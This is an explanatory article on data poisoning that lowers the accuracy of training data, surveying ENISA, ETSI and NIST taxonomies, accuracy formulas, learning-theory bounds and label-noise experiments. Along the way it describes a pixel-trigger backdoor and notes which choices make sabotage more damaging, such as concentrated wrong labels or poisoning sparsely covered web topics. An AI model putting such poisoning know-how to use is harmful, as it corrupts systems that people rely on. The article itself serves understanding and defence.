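# Deliberately lowering the accuracy of training data, by editing records or by mixing good and bad datasets

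## What it means to reduce the accuracy of training data

A machine-learning model is trained on a large collection of records, called training data. A learning algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit those records. Someone who wants the model to perform badly can therefore target the data instead of the software, either by changing records or by mixing in a second, much less reliable dataset. Security researchers usually classify such attacks as data poisoning, the general term for tampering with training data.

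ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lists "Reducing data accuracy" as one of 74 threats to AI systems in *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (December 2020). The one-sentence entry describes two methods. The first is direct modification, which means changing labels, values or text in existing records. The second is blending, which ENISA describes as "mixing datasets with highly different degrees of quality".

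According to the entry, the threat harms two security properties, integrity and availability. Integrity means that data or a system is in its proper state, free of improper changes, so a falsified label breaches it immediately. Availability means that people who rely on a system can use it when they need it. A model trained on bad labels can harm availability even though it still runs and gives answers. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), a specification from the European telecommunications standards body, states that a compromised AI component makes inaccurate inferences, which violates the system's integrity, and that significant enough degradation also amounts to a loss of availability, though it gives no figure for "significant enough". For example, a bank will switch off a fraud detector that flags every third honest payment, even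 if the software still runs.

ENISA's table lists the entry twice in identical words, once under nefarious activity, with integrity and availability as the affected properties, and once under unintentional damage, with integrity alone. The repetition is deliberate, because some threats can arise from malice or from accident, but the missing availability is harder to justify. Merging the same two datasets degrades a model equally whether the merge is careless or malicious, so if one can put a system out of use, so can the other. The omission looks like an inconsistency, since for bad labelling the table lists availability alone under unintentional damage.

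Two major taxonomies from 2025 have no separate entry for reducing data accuracy. ETSI's threat tree puts data poisoning under information corruption, a kind of manipulation, and treats incomplete data as information loss. In its taxonomy AI 100-2, NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data "by either inserting or modifying training samples". Modifying samples covers ENISA's direct modification, and inserting them covers most blending. If the attack lowers the model's overall performance, NIST calls it availability poisoning.

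That simplification is reasonable, since ENISA's list also has separate entries for data poisoning, data tampering and label manipulation, all of which can lower accuracy. But it leaves out accidental inaccuracy, because NIST's scope excludes inaccuracy without an adversary. "Inserting samples" also suggests that the attacker creates the bad records, whereas ENISA's blending also covers an existing dataset that is poor but that nobody has tampered with.

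### How to put a number on accuracy

Training data can be pictured as a table in which each row is a record. Most columns are features, the input values the model uses, such as a customer's age or occupation. One column is the target, the answer the model must learn. When the target is a category, such as "dog" or "wolf", it is called a label. To measure how good the finished model is, engineers hold back clean test data, which are records with correct values that are not used in training, and compare the model's answers with them.

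Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, give formulas for the accuracy of each part of the table. For a categorical feature $c$ in a dataset of $n$ records, they count the values that differ from the truth:

$$\text{cFAcc}(c) = 1 - \frac{\text{mismatches}(c)}{n}$$

For a numerical feature the size of the error matters too, so they take the average distance between the true values $gt_j$ and the recorded values $v_j$ and divide it by the mean of the true values:

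$$\text{nFAcc}(c) = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}|gt_j - v_j|}{\text{mean\_gt}(c)}$$

Suppose four people are 20, 40, 60 and 80 years old and a table lists their ages as 25, 40, 55 and 90. The distances from the true ages are 5, 0, 5 and 10, which average 5. The mean true age is 50, so the column's accuracy is 1 − 5/50, or 0.9. For a whole dataset, Budach and colleagues average the scores of categorical and numerical columns separately, because the two kinds of score have different ranges.

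Target accuracy is calculated the same way, but on the target column. For categorical labels, it is the share of records with the correct label. Most of the evidence on deliberate inaccuracy concerns target accuracy.

The numerical formula has no lower bound, and it gives a negative score when the average error is larger than the mean. The score also depends on where the scale's zero is. An average error of one degree on a mean temperature of 10 °C gives 0.90, while the same readings in kelvin give more than 0.99. A numerical score therefore means little outside its own column, and "the data is 90% accurate" is clear only for categorical data.

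All these formulas require the ground truth, which is a more serious limitation for anyone who hopes to catch an attacker. Budach and colleagues had it because they started with clean tables and deliberately corrupted them. A company that buys a dataset has only the recorded values, and if it had all the true values, it would train on those instead.

Accuracy is also narrower than quality, the word ENISA uses to describe blending. Budach and colleagues count six dimensions of quality, including completeness (no missing values), uniqueness (no duplicates) and balance between classes. A dataset can be poor on all three and contain no false values. Mixing it into a good dataset would fit ENISA's description of blending without lowering accuracy. The entry's two routes, editing records and mixing datasets, are therefore ways of doing the same thing only if "quality" is read as "accuracy" throughout.

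### Honest mistakes and backdoors

A wrong record doesn't show whether the error was deliberate. If a tired annotator labels a photo of an angry dog as a wolf, and a saboteur gives the same photo the same label, the two datasets are identical and the algorithm learns the same thing from both. Studies of ordinary labelling mistakes therefore show what effect a saboteur would have by making the same mistakes. They are much less informative about a saboteur who chooses errors carefully.

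Backdoors also involve false records, but they are meant to cause errors only on inputs the attacker chooses. In ENISA's example, an attacker adds an image with a certain pixel pattern and the label "policeman" to the training data of a surveillance system. After the system is deployed, he puts on a T-shirt with that pattern and walks past the camera with a gun in his hand without setting off an alarm. The "policeman" label is false, so the data has become slightly less accurate in the literal sense. But the attacker wants the classifier to keep working for everybody else, because a classifier that visibly fails will soon be taken out of service. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes untargeted attacks, which reduce a model's overall performance, from targeted attacks, which mislead it on particular samples and preserve its general performance.

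A backdoored model can pass an ordinary test on clean data because the trigger never appears there. Availability poisoning degrades the whole model, and NIST notes that the usual performance metrics generally expose it. The test data must be clean, though, and it won't be if a team draws its test set from the same corrupted table as its training data.

### Errors by chance, errors by design

Two datasets with the same target accuracy can harm a model by very different amounts. For example, a collection of animal photos might have 1,000 wrong labels. If the errors are random, a cat is as likely to be labeled a horse as a dog is to be labeled a wolf. An attacker choosing the errors might instead relabel only huskies as wolves, because huskies are the dogs closest to the boundary between dogs and wolves that the model has to learn. The formula counts every wrong label equally, so the accuracy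 is the same in both cases.

ENISA draws this distinction in its entry on label manipulation, which separates random changes from attacks in which an adversary with some knowledge of the model looks for the most vulnerable labels. According to NIST, plain label flipping requires no knowledge of the model's internals but may need a large percentage of bad samples. More refined attacks use optimisation to find the samples that will most increase the error of the model trained on them. These attacks may require access to the model and the training data. An attacker without that access can still guess which samples to choose, and the huskies would be easy to guess.

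Bad data can also be divided into irrelevant data, from which a model learns nothing about the task, and contradictory data, from which it learns a wrong answer. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) made irrelevant documents by stringing together invented words of three to eight random letters, and added them to ordinary web text. Their example of contradictory data is the sentence "The capital of France is Copenhagen".

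Irrelevant data changes the distribution of inputs, which is the mix of texts the model sees, but not the right continuation of any real sentence. Contradictory data changes the conditional distribution, which is how likely each answer is to follow a given input. Mohri and colleagues hypothesise that language models are highly resistant to changes in the input distribution, but that wrong answers can degrade their performance. For the French capital example, this is an expectation, not an experimental result.

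The random strings hardly fall under ENISA's entry, because a string of invented letters contains no claim that could be true or false, and the accuracy formulas have nothing to compare it with. Yet the strings are low-quality text, and mixing them into a training set is one of the two methods ENISA describes. ENISA has another entry for flooding a labelled dataset with random samples, which it lists as a threat to availability only. For judging harm, it seems safer to ask first whether the added data contradicts the task or is merely unrelated to it, and only then how much of it there is.

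### Two ways to 90.4%

Direct modification and blending can produce datasets with the same overall accuracy but different contents, as a numerical example shows. The example uses categorical labels, and both methods start from a source with a target accuracy of 98%.

| | Blending | Direct modification |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 80,000 records, 1,600 wrong | 100,000 records, 2,000 wrong |
| Intervention | Add 20,000 records that are 60% accurate, 8,000 of them wrong | Falsify 7,600 correct labels |
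| Final set | 100,000 records, 9,600 wrong | 100,000 records, 9,600 wrong |
| Target accuracy | 90.4% | 90.4% |

The accuracy of a blend is the average of its parts' accuracies, weighted by size: 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 60% = 90.4%. Both final sets have a corruption rate (the share of records that are wrong) of 9.6%, so any measure based only on the overall rate will be the same for both.

Errors are much easier for an auditor to isolate in the blend than in the edited dataset, provided someone noted which source each record came from. In the blend, 8,000 of the 9,600 errors, or five in six, are in one source that makes up a fifth of the records. An auditor who checks 50 records from each source by hand should find about 20 wrong labels in the poor source and one in the good one, which is enough to tell them apart. Discarding the poor source leaves 80,000 records at 98% accuracy. It also removes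 12,000 correct records, which is an acceptable loss. Scattered edits are spread throughout the dataset, so any sample of 50 records should contain about five errors, and there is no subset to discard. If a blend has been shuffled into one table with no record of the sources, its errors are just as hard to isolate.

The data also has to be repaired before training. According to ETSI, undoing the effect of malicious data on a finished model is extremely difficult without significant retraining, which requires a large amount of reliable data. Even if the bad source is clearly labelled, its owner may have to pay for training twice.

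The routes also differ in what they do to the correct records. Blending keeps them all and adds more, taking the team from 78,400 correct records to 90,400, but it also adds many wrong ones. Editing makes some correct records wrong, reducing their number from 98,000 to 90,400. Whether the extra correct records make up for the extra errors depends on the learner and on the kind of error, so it can't be judged from the accuracy figure alone.

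A careless test would also mislead the team. If they set aside a random tenth of either final set as test data, about 9.6% of the test labels will be wrong, and a flawless model would score only around 90.4%. A model that had learned a regular mistake from the bad labels could even score higher than the flawless one.

### Who has the access

Modifying records directly requires write access to them. Insiders are the obvious candidates, and ENISA lists employees and contractors who might sabotage a company's dataset, as well as colleagues who might corrupt it by accident. If another company hosts the data, its staff or an intruder in its systems may also have write access. Hired annotators don't need to alter existing records, because they can enter inaccurate labels when they first create them.

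Blending can lower accuracy without any change to the good data, as long as the people who train the model accept the poor data. A supplier can deliver poor data, knowingly or not, and ENISA warns that people sometimes choose data because it is available, without considering its quality. An insider who picks the sources can introduce poor data with one purchasing decision, which he can excuse more easily than secretly falsifying 7,600 labels.

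Outsiders who can write to a public source can also lower the accuracy of training data. Zhao and colleagues list open datasets, web scraping and third-party vendors as the points where poisoned data gets in, and note that training data is too large and varied for checking every sample to be practical. Someone who edits a public web page modifies a record directly, but for the team that later scrapes the page, the effect is like mixing in a source that is less accurate than the others.

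Outside attackers often control a record's content but not its label. In NIST's example of malware detection, attackers can submit files to a shared platform, but antivirus engines or other external methods assign the labels. These attackers can degrade the features but cannot directly lower the accuracy of the labels.

NIST says that poisoning attacks are difficult to mount in the real world because they require control over the training process, but also that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use. Both can be true if that fraction is small. In the example above, the poor source supplied a fifth of all records. A data supplier can deliver that much, and an insider can approve it. An outsider with a few hundred web pages would contribute only a tiny part of a web-scale collection, and would probably do better to pick a subject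 on which the collection holds few other documents.

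## What theory says about how much inaccuracy a learner can absorb

Random labeling errors make a dataset behave like a smaller one, and adding records makes up for them. Errors chosen by an adversary can keep the model's error rate above a minimum that no amount of extra data can lower. Both results come from learning theory, the mathematical study of how many examples a learner needs to find a nearly correct rule.

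### Random flips shrink the dataset

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied a simple case with two possible labels. Each record's label is flipped independently with the same probability η, which is below one half. The input values stay correct.

If a fraction η = 0.2 of the labels in a collection of dog and wolf photos is wrong, about eight in ten dog photos are labeled "dog" and two are labeled "wolf". The two wrong labels cancel two of the right ones, which leaves a net majority of six in ten. In general, the net majority is (1 − η) − η, or 1 − 2η. At η = 0.5 it is zero, and the labels carry no information about which animal a photo shows.

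Angluin and Laird show that the same factor governs the choice between whole rules. Suppose a candidate rule is wrong on a share $d$ of all inputs. It disagrees with a noisy record if the rule is wrong and the label right, or if the rule is right and the label flipped. The probability of a disagreement is

$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + d(1-2\eta)$$

The correct rule has $d = 0$, so it disagrees with a share η of the records. A rule with error ε disagrees with an additional ε(1 − 2η) of them. On average, the correct rule still disagrees with fewer records, but the gap is smaller than it would be with accurate data.

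Chance fluctuations in an average shrink with the square root of the number of records. To detect a margin 0.6 times as wide, a learner therefore needs 1/0.6² times as many records, or about 2.8 times. Turned round, this gives the effective sample size, the number of clean records that would be worth as much to the learner as $D$ corrupted ones:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = D(1-2\eta)^2$$

| Share of labels flipped | What 10,000 records are worth |
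|---|---|
| 5% | 8,100 |
| 10% | 6,400 |
| 20% | 3,600 |
| 30% | 1,600 |
| 40% | 400 |

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, state the formula in this form as background to a scaling law that they measured on language models. They also suggest a simpler approximation for the effective size, $D$ times the square of the share of correct labels, but it is much too high. With 20% of the labels flipped, it gives 10,000 records an effective size of 6,400, while their own lemma gives 3,600.

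The result assumes that the flips are independent of each other and of the input, that one of the candidate rules is correct, and that the learner can find the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples. Angluin and Laird prove that this search is computationally intractable in general, even for some very simple families of rules, but they give a fast method for one useful family.

The learner doesn't have to know the corruption rate η in advance. The correct rule disagrees with a share η of the records, and every other rule disagrees with at least as many, so the lowest disagreement rate among the candidate rules is an estimate of η. In principle, a team could measure the corruption rate of its data this way without any verified labels. But a task for which no candidate rule is correct would look exactly like a corrupted dataset.

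Angluin and Laird imagine a customs official who is learning to recognise smugglers and wants to be 98% sure of finding a rule that is right at least 80% of the time. If the official has 1,000 candidate rules, a standard bound on sampling error requires about 1,600 inspected travellers at η = 0.2 and about 14,400 at η = 0.4, a ninefold increase that matches the formula. At η = 0 the same bound requires 576 travellers, but a separate argument for clean data shows that 55 are enough, because one disagreement then rules out a candidate for good. Part of this difference comes from a loose bound, which Laird later improved. Even so, when a perfect rule exists, the first few errors probably increase the number of examples needed by more than (1 − 2η)² suggests.

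In *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, van Rooyen and Williamson (2015) studied how much loss is unavoidable whatever the algorithm. Under their general lower bound, $D$ records are worth at most $D(1-2\eta)$ clean ones, which is 6,000 out of 10,000 at η = 0.2. A better algorithm might therefore get more than 3,600 clean records' worth of information from the data, but it cannot eliminate the loss. Their main results apply where the error falls slowly, with the square root of the number of records, and they describe their work on faster learning as preliminary.

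With three classes, if a wrong label is equally likely to be either of the two wrong answers, the right answer stays the most common one until two thirds of the labels are wrong. By the same paper's upper bound, 10,000 records with 40% wrong labels are worth about 1,100 correctly labelled records, compared with 400 for two classes. Errors do less harm when they are spread over many wrong answers, so a saboteur can do more damage by always giving the same wrong answer.

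### Errors that an adversary places

Random errors are a poor model of deliberate sabotage. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li analysed a harsher model introduced by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. Each time the learner asks for an example, there is a fixed probability that an adversary supplies it. The adversary can choose both the input and the label, knows the correct rule and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power.

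Kearns and Li prove that a learner can guarantee an error below ε only if the adversary's share of the examples is less than

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For a target error of 5%, the limit is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. If the errors were random, a learner could cope with 40% wrong labels, given 25 times as much data.

The proof constructs two situations that produce identical data. In a simplified version, an honest collection has 2,000 photos, including 100 of huskies correctly labeled "dog". The adversary adds 100 husky photos labeled "wolf", and so controls 100 of 2,100 records, or 4.8%. The learner now has 100 huskies with each label. The collection would be the same if huskies were really wolves and the adversary had added the 100 labeled "dog". Whichever label the learner chooses, in one of the two situations it is wrong about huskies, which make up 5% of the honest photos.

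Collecting more photos doesn't break the tie, because the adversary's contribution grows with the collection. A collection a thousand times as large has 100,000 huskies with each label. Extra data helps against randomly flipped labels because the lead of the right labels grows faster than the chance fluctuations, but here the right labels have no lead.

Kearns and Li also show that a learner can get fairly close to this limit. With a finite set of rules, enough data and unlimited time to search, it reaches the target as long as the adversary's share of the records is below ε/4. For a 5% target, then, a learner can tolerate less than 1.25% malicious records, but not 4.8%. Between those rates, whether it reaches the target depends on the rules and the method.

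Learners that receive only one kind of example tolerate much less error. Kearns and Li consider rules that require every yes-or-no condition in a set to hold, such as a checklist for approving a loan. If the learner sees only approved cases and there are 21 possible conditions, it can tolerate an error rate of less than ε/20, or 0.25% when the target error is 5%. This limit holds even if the errors are ordinary misclassifications.

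An insider who can edit records needs fewer false labels than an adversary who can only add records. The adversary has to match the 100 correct husky labels with 100 false ones, while the insider can put the wrong label in the majority by overwriting 51 of the 100. Those 51 edits change about 2.5% of the records in a collection of 2,000. The dataset's target accuracy is still above 97%, but the rule that fits it best is wrong on 5% of photos.

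Theorists call this second kind of attack nasty noise, and the kind in which chance decides which records the adversary controls malicious noise. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, give the best errors that a learner can guarantee when a share η of the records is corrupt:

| Who picks the corrupted records | Best error | At η = 1% | At η = 10% |
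|---|---|---|---|
| Chance (malicious noise) | η/(1 − η) | 1.0% | 11.1% |
| The adversary (nasty noise) | 2η | 2.0% | 20.0% |

The first row is Kearns and Li's limit, solved for the error. Both rows assume that the learner always gives the same answer to the same input. Randomised rules can do better. For example, labelling each husky by coin toss would be wrong for only about half of them, whichever label was correct.

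Errors chosen by a saboteur reduce an ideal learner's accuracy roughly in proportion to their number. Someone who controls 1% of the records can spoil a model that has to be right 99.9% of the time, but these limits don't show that they could make an ordinary model useless. Real learners may do much worse because they have limited computing time. Blanc and colleagues construct tasks on which a fast algorithm can handle malicious noise, but no fast algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at a tiny fraction of that rate. The proof relies on a standard cryptographic assumption and the tasks are artificial, so the result shows that fast algorithms lack a general guarantee, but it doesn't predict how photo classifiers will perform.

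Some algorithms avoid that extreme gap. If a learner's output doesn't change when someone adds two records with the same input and opposite labels, it can be converted into one that tolerates nasty noise at just under half the malicious rate. But a learner that ignores such pairs loses evidence. When each input has only one right label, at least one record in the pair must be false, and Blanc and colleagues use this fact in an algorithm that does better against malicious noise.

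### Pooling a good source with a bad one

Crammer, Kearns and Wortman (2005), in *Learning from Data of Variable Quality*, study the case closest to blending, in which a learner has several piles of records, each with its own rate of random flips, and must decide which piles to pool. Adding a pile enlarges the sample, which reduces chance fluctuations, but adding one that is worse than the others also raises the average error rate. They prove that the best choice under their bound is to start with the cleanest pile and add whole piles in order of quality, up to some cut-off.

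Under the formula for random flips, adding inaccurate records to a clean dataset can make it less useful. Suppose a team has 5,000 clean records and adds 5,000 in which 40% of the labels are wrong. The pool has 10,000 records with an average flip rate of 20%, so it is equivalent to 10,000 × 0.6², or 3,600, clean records. The team would have done better to use only the original 5,000.

A team that knows which source each record came from can do better still, because it can give the poor records less weight. If a record from source $i$ has weight $w_i$ and the source has $n_i$ records, the effective size becomes

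$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i n_i (1-2\eta_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2 n_i}$$

The numerator measures the signal that survives the flips, and the denominator measures the random variation. Each record's best weight is proportional to 1 − 2η, so a record from the poor source should count one fifth as much as a clean one.

| Treatment of the 5,000 poor records | Weight | Effective size |
|---|---|---|
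| Pool them as equals | 1 | 6,000² / 10,000 = 3,600 |
| Discard them | 0 | 5,000 |
| Weight them by reliability | 0.2 | 5,200² / 5,200 = 5,200 |

With the best weights, the effective sizes of the sources add up. The clean source contributes 5,000 and the poor one 5,000 × 0.2², or 200, so including the poor source is only slightly better than discarding it. Scott and Zhang (2019) derive this weighting in *Learning from Multiple Corrupted Sources, with Application to Learning from Label Proportions* for learners that know the flip rate of each source. Knowing which source each record came from helps mainly by avoiding the fall to 3,600 that occurs when the sources are pooled without weights. A team can measure the flip rates by testing each source separately.

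Adding a bad source without weights can still help. By the same formula, a source with a flip rate of 25% or less improves a clean dataset in any quantity. A source with a 40% flip rate does harm until it is 15 times as large as the clean one, which is 75,000 poor records for a clean set of 5,000. The damage is greatest at 15,000 poor records, when the pool is worth only 3,200 clean records. A saboteur who adds more than 15,000 does less damage by this measure.

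If their errors are random and there are only two labels, the two datasets with 90.4% accuracy in the previous section are each worth about 65,300 clean records. The blend started from 80,000 records, worth about 73,700 clean ones, so it lost 11% of its value despite gaining 12,000 correct labels. The edited set started from 100,000 records, worth about 92,200 clean ones, and lost 29%.

All these figures are approximate, as a simulation by Crammer and colleagues illustrates. They trained a simple classifier on 12 piles, ranging from 20 records with almost no errors to 5,000 records with useless labels. The best result came from using only the first eight piles, which hold 3,670 of the 15,170 records and have flip rates of up to 10%. Their bound gave the same cut-off, although it greatly overestimated the error. The effective-size formula would have included the first ten piles, up to a flip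 rate of 30%. One likely reason is that the formula undervalues nearly clean records when a perfect rule exists, as in the customs example.

Correcting sources for label errors can also backfire if a team then weights them all equally. Scott and Zhang's method first corrects each source for its known flip rate, which magnifies the random fluctuations of a bad source. In their example, there are ten sources of 100 records each, nine with 1% of labels flipped and one with 49%. Under their bound, the 1,000 records are equivalent to about 860 clean ones with the best weights, but only about four with equal weights after correction.

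The results so far assume that the worse source's errors are random. *Learning from Multiple Sources* (Crammer, Kearns and Wortman, 2008) allows sources to differ systematically, for example when one supplier labels every husky a wolf. Its bound on the final error includes a term for the average disagreement between the sources and the truth, and more records from the bad supplier don't shrink this term. The bound can be loose, so it doesn't prove that harm occurs. The husky example does, because once the bad supplier provides more than half of the husky records, most huskies in the data are labelled wolves, and each further delivery increases that majority.

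### Outside the assumptions

Even without a saboteur, real labelling errors cluster on difficult inputs. Angluin and Laird give an example in which this alone leads the learner to the wrong rule. The right answer is "yes" for both of two kinds of input. The first kind makes up 10% of the data and has 60% of its labels flipped, while the second makes up 90% and has 48% flipped. The average flip rate is 49.2%, which is under one half. Yet the correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the records, while a rule that answers "no" for the first kind disagrees with only 47.2%. The learner therefore picks the wrong rule, and does so more reliably with more data. The flip rate has to be below one half for every kind of input, not just on average. Scott and Zhang's bound covers errors that depend on the input, but only if the learner knows the flip rate for each input, which they concede is rare.

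None of these formulas measures the effect of less accurate features. Angluin and Laird point out that if the features are garbled as well as the labels, the learner trains on a different mix of cases from the one it will meet in use.

Large neural networks fall outside the theorems for another reason. The guarantees require a set of candidate rules that is small compared with the data, so that no rule can fit many false labels by accident. A large network can often fit every record in its training set, including the false ones. The rule that disagrees with the fewest labels is then one that has memorised the false ones, and the bound of Crammer and colleagues allows an error rate above 100%, so it rules nothing out. The theorems therefore don't establish whether such a network would cope with 20% wrong labels.

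These assumptions fit text even less well. The theorems treat records as independent draws, but a large collection of web pages repeats the same facts many times in slightly different words, so one false sentence about the capital of France is outnumbered by a great many true ones. A sentence also has far more than two possible continuations. "Paris" can remain the most common answer even when most of the sentences are false, provided the errors are scattered over hundreds of wrong capitals. If the errors all name Copenhagen, "Paris" loses its majority once half the sentences are false.

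## Experiments that change labels and values

The theorems don't show how well ordinary machine-learning software works when a fifth of its labels are wrong. The broadest test is *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance on Tabular Data* (Mohammed, Budach and colleagues, 2024), published in *Information Systems* in 2025. In it, the group behind the accuracy formulas, at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam, extended its study to 19 algorithms. The group took ten real datasets and corrupted them one dimension of quality at a time.

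For classification and regression, the team split each dataset into 80% training data and 20% test data, then put errors into the training part, the test part or both. Putting errors only in the training part isolates their effect on the model, because the test answers are still right. The team raised the amount of corruption in steps of ten percentage points and, for nearly all algorithms, averaged five runs with different random choices.

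### Random label errors

The team used four of the tables for classification: 1,000 German loans from the 1970s, 1,473 answers to an Indonesian survey on contraception, 7,032 customers of a fictional phone company, and just over a million Mexican COVID patients. To corrupt a label, they replaced it with a different one chosen at random.

They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the animals a model calls wolves that really are wolves, and recall is the share of the real wolves that it finds:

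$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A model that finds 60 of 100 wolves and also labels 20 dogs as wolves has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.67. Mohammed and colleagues calculated F1 for each class and averaged the results, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

With up to 20% of the training labels flipped, most algorithms lost no more than ten percentage points of F1. That is tolerable for some purposes, but a classifier that starts at 0.70 would lose a seventh of its score. Once the share of correct training labels fell to one divided by the number of classes, every algorithm did worse than a baseline that guesses labels in proportion to their frequency. Theory would predict this threshold, which is half the labels wrong with two classes and two thirds with three.

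Between those two points, the datasets behaved differently. On the loans and the contraception survey, performance fell almost in a straight line from the first errors. On the COVID table, it held up until it collapsed at 50%, and most algorithms followed the same pattern on the phone customer data. The effective sample size probably explains much of this, since a very large table has enough records to make up for the errors until the labels are nearly useless. With 40% of the labels flipped, the 800 loans in the training set carry about as much information as 32 clean ones, while the roughly 820,000 COVID records still carry about as much as 33,000.

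The damage also depends on the algorithm. On the phone-customer data, the performance of a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions) and a nearest-neighbour classifier (which copies the labels of the most similar records) declined steadily, while that of the other algorithms held up. Both methods rely on small groups of records, and a decision tree with standard settings keeps splitting until it reproduces nearly every training label, including the false ones. On the loan and phone-customer data, results varied most from run to run for the neural networks and the support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two classes. A team that trains only once on a corrupted table might therefore see far more or far less damage than average.

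Khan and Abusaqer (2026) tested lower corruption rates on images in a smaller comparison, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*. They trained three classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits and, separately, on 8,000 images of clothing, each with ten classes. They replaced randomly selected labels with random wrong ones and measured accuracy on 2,000 clean test images.

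| Images | Model | No flips | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Logistic regression | 90.05% | 87.65% | 85.90% | 83.00% |
| Digits | Linear support vector machine | 84.00% | 81.25% | 80.45% | 79.05% |
| Digits | Random forest | 94.75% | 94.20% | 94.40% | 94.00% |
| Clothing | Logistic regression | 82.95% | 81.05% | 79.75% | 77.95% |
| Clothing | Linear support vector machine | 76.65% | 71.50% | 70.05% | 70.65% |
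| Clothing | Random forest | 84.55% | 83.85% | 83.95% | 84.35% |

The false labels barely affected the random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, each trained on a different sample of the records. A single tree may memorise a false label, but the false labels are spread over nine wrong classes, so they rarely agree and are outvoted. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, lost five to seven points at the highest rate of false labels.

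Small differences in this table mean little, because Khan and Abusaqer used only one fixed random seed. The support vector machine scored better on clothing with 20% of labels flipped than with 10%, surely by chance. The random forest's drop in accuracy on clothing at 20% amounts to four images out of 2,000.

TabPFN is one of the newer models that need no training on each new table. It is a pretrained network that takes the labelled records as part of its input and predicts the missing labels directly. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* reports that TabPFN is highly robust on two-class tasks as the share of mislabelled records rises. The experiment used synthetic errors, so it doesn't show how TabPFN would perform if someone deliberately chose which records to mislabel.

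### Wrong values in the features

Mohammed and colleagues corrupted features by replacing categories, such as a customer's type of contract, with others chosen at random, and by adding random noise to every number in a column. On the contraception survey, the classifiers' performance declined little until feature accuracy fell to about 0.8. It then declined more steeply, and dropped below the baseline when feature accuracy was somewhere between 0.4 and 0.2.

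Lowering feature accuracy takes many more edits than lowering target (label) accuracy. At the 20% level, corrupting the survey's training labels means changing about 236 cells, while corrupting its features means changing about 1,650 categorical values and adding noise to more than 2,300 numbers. Because label errors did harm from the start and feature errors at first barely did, a saboteur with a limited number of edits would do more damage by changing this table's labels.

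The COVID table gave the opposite result. Feature errors caused a sharp early drop, after which the scores stayed roughly level from an accuracy of 0.6 down to 0.3, while label errors did little until half the labels were wrong. A likely reason is that extra records cancel random label errors but don't cancel feature errors. In the simplest case, a straight line fitted to one numerical feature, noise in the feature flattens the line:

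$$\text{fitted slope} = \text{true slope} \times \frac{\text{variance of the feature}}{\text{variance of the feature} + \text{variance of the noise}}$$

If the noise has the same variance as the feature, the fitted slope is half the true one, however many records there are. Statisticians call this attenuation. The COVID table has mostly categorical features, so this result doesn't apply to it directly, but swapping categories at random also weakens the link between a feature and the answer.

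Mohammed and colleagues plotted the average of the categorical and numerical scores, so the curves can't show which kind of feature error did the harm. They caution that the four datasets differ too much to support a general rule beyond the initial robustness.

### Predicting numbers

In regression, the model predicts a number. Mohammed and colleagues used house prices, film ratings, used-car prices and the ages of the COVID patients. They scored the models by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true answers that the model explains. A perfect model scores 1, a model that always predicts the average scores 0, and a model whose predictions are worse than the average scores below 0.

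Errors in the features generally did more harm here than errors in the target, which fits the formula for attenuation. The target errors were random noise with an average of zero, so overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel, and a fitted line barely moves if there are enough records for each feature. As target accuracy fell, linear regression stayed fairly constant on the used-car data, which had 15,157 records and eight features, but deteriorated badly on the housing data, which had 1,460 records and 79 features.

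On the used-car data, a single decision tree and a random forest became much less accurate, while gradient boosting, which builds many trees in sequence, held fairly steady. But the random forest had been stable on images. One explanation is that a forest classifies images by majority vote, which discards a scattered minority of wrong answers, but it predicts numbers by averaging, which includes them all.

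Feature errors hurt most on the used-car table, which Mohammed and colleagues point out has the fewest features. Their scaling of the noise may also have contributed, because they made it proportional to each column's mean and one column is the car's year. Noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the mean shifts a year such as 2017 by about 160 years on average. The column would still have a feature accuracy of about 0.92, although nobody could use it to tell a new car from an old one. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of more plausible date errors, such as being three years out.

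Zero-average noise is also the least harmful kind of target error. Suppose one dealer's records misstate car prices by 5% on average, half of them too high and half too low, while another dealer's are all 5% too high. The formula gives both sets a target accuracy of about 0.95. A line fitted to many of the first dealer's records will be nearly right, but a line fitted to the second dealer's will be 5% too high no matter how many records are used. The regression results therefore apply much better to careless record-keeping than to deliberate inflation.

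### When the test data has the same errors

All of these results use clean test data. A team that draws its test set from the corrupted table will get a different score, which can be too low or too high.

Wrong labels in the test set make a good classifier look worse than it is. With two classes and 20% of the test labels flipped at random, a classifier that is right 75% of the time scores only 65%. It gets 60% from right answers with right labels (0.75 × 0.8) and 5% from wrong answers that match a flipped label (0.25 × 0.2). Mohammed and colleagues found a similar loss when they trained on clean data and flipped 20% of the test labels, with F1 falling by up to ten points. They warn that a team might scrap a model because it failed a test with wrong labels.

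Their clustering experiments isolate the same effect. Clustering algorithms group records without using labels, so changing the labels can't affect the groups. The scores still fell as target accuracy dropped, because the team compared the groups with the corrupted labels.

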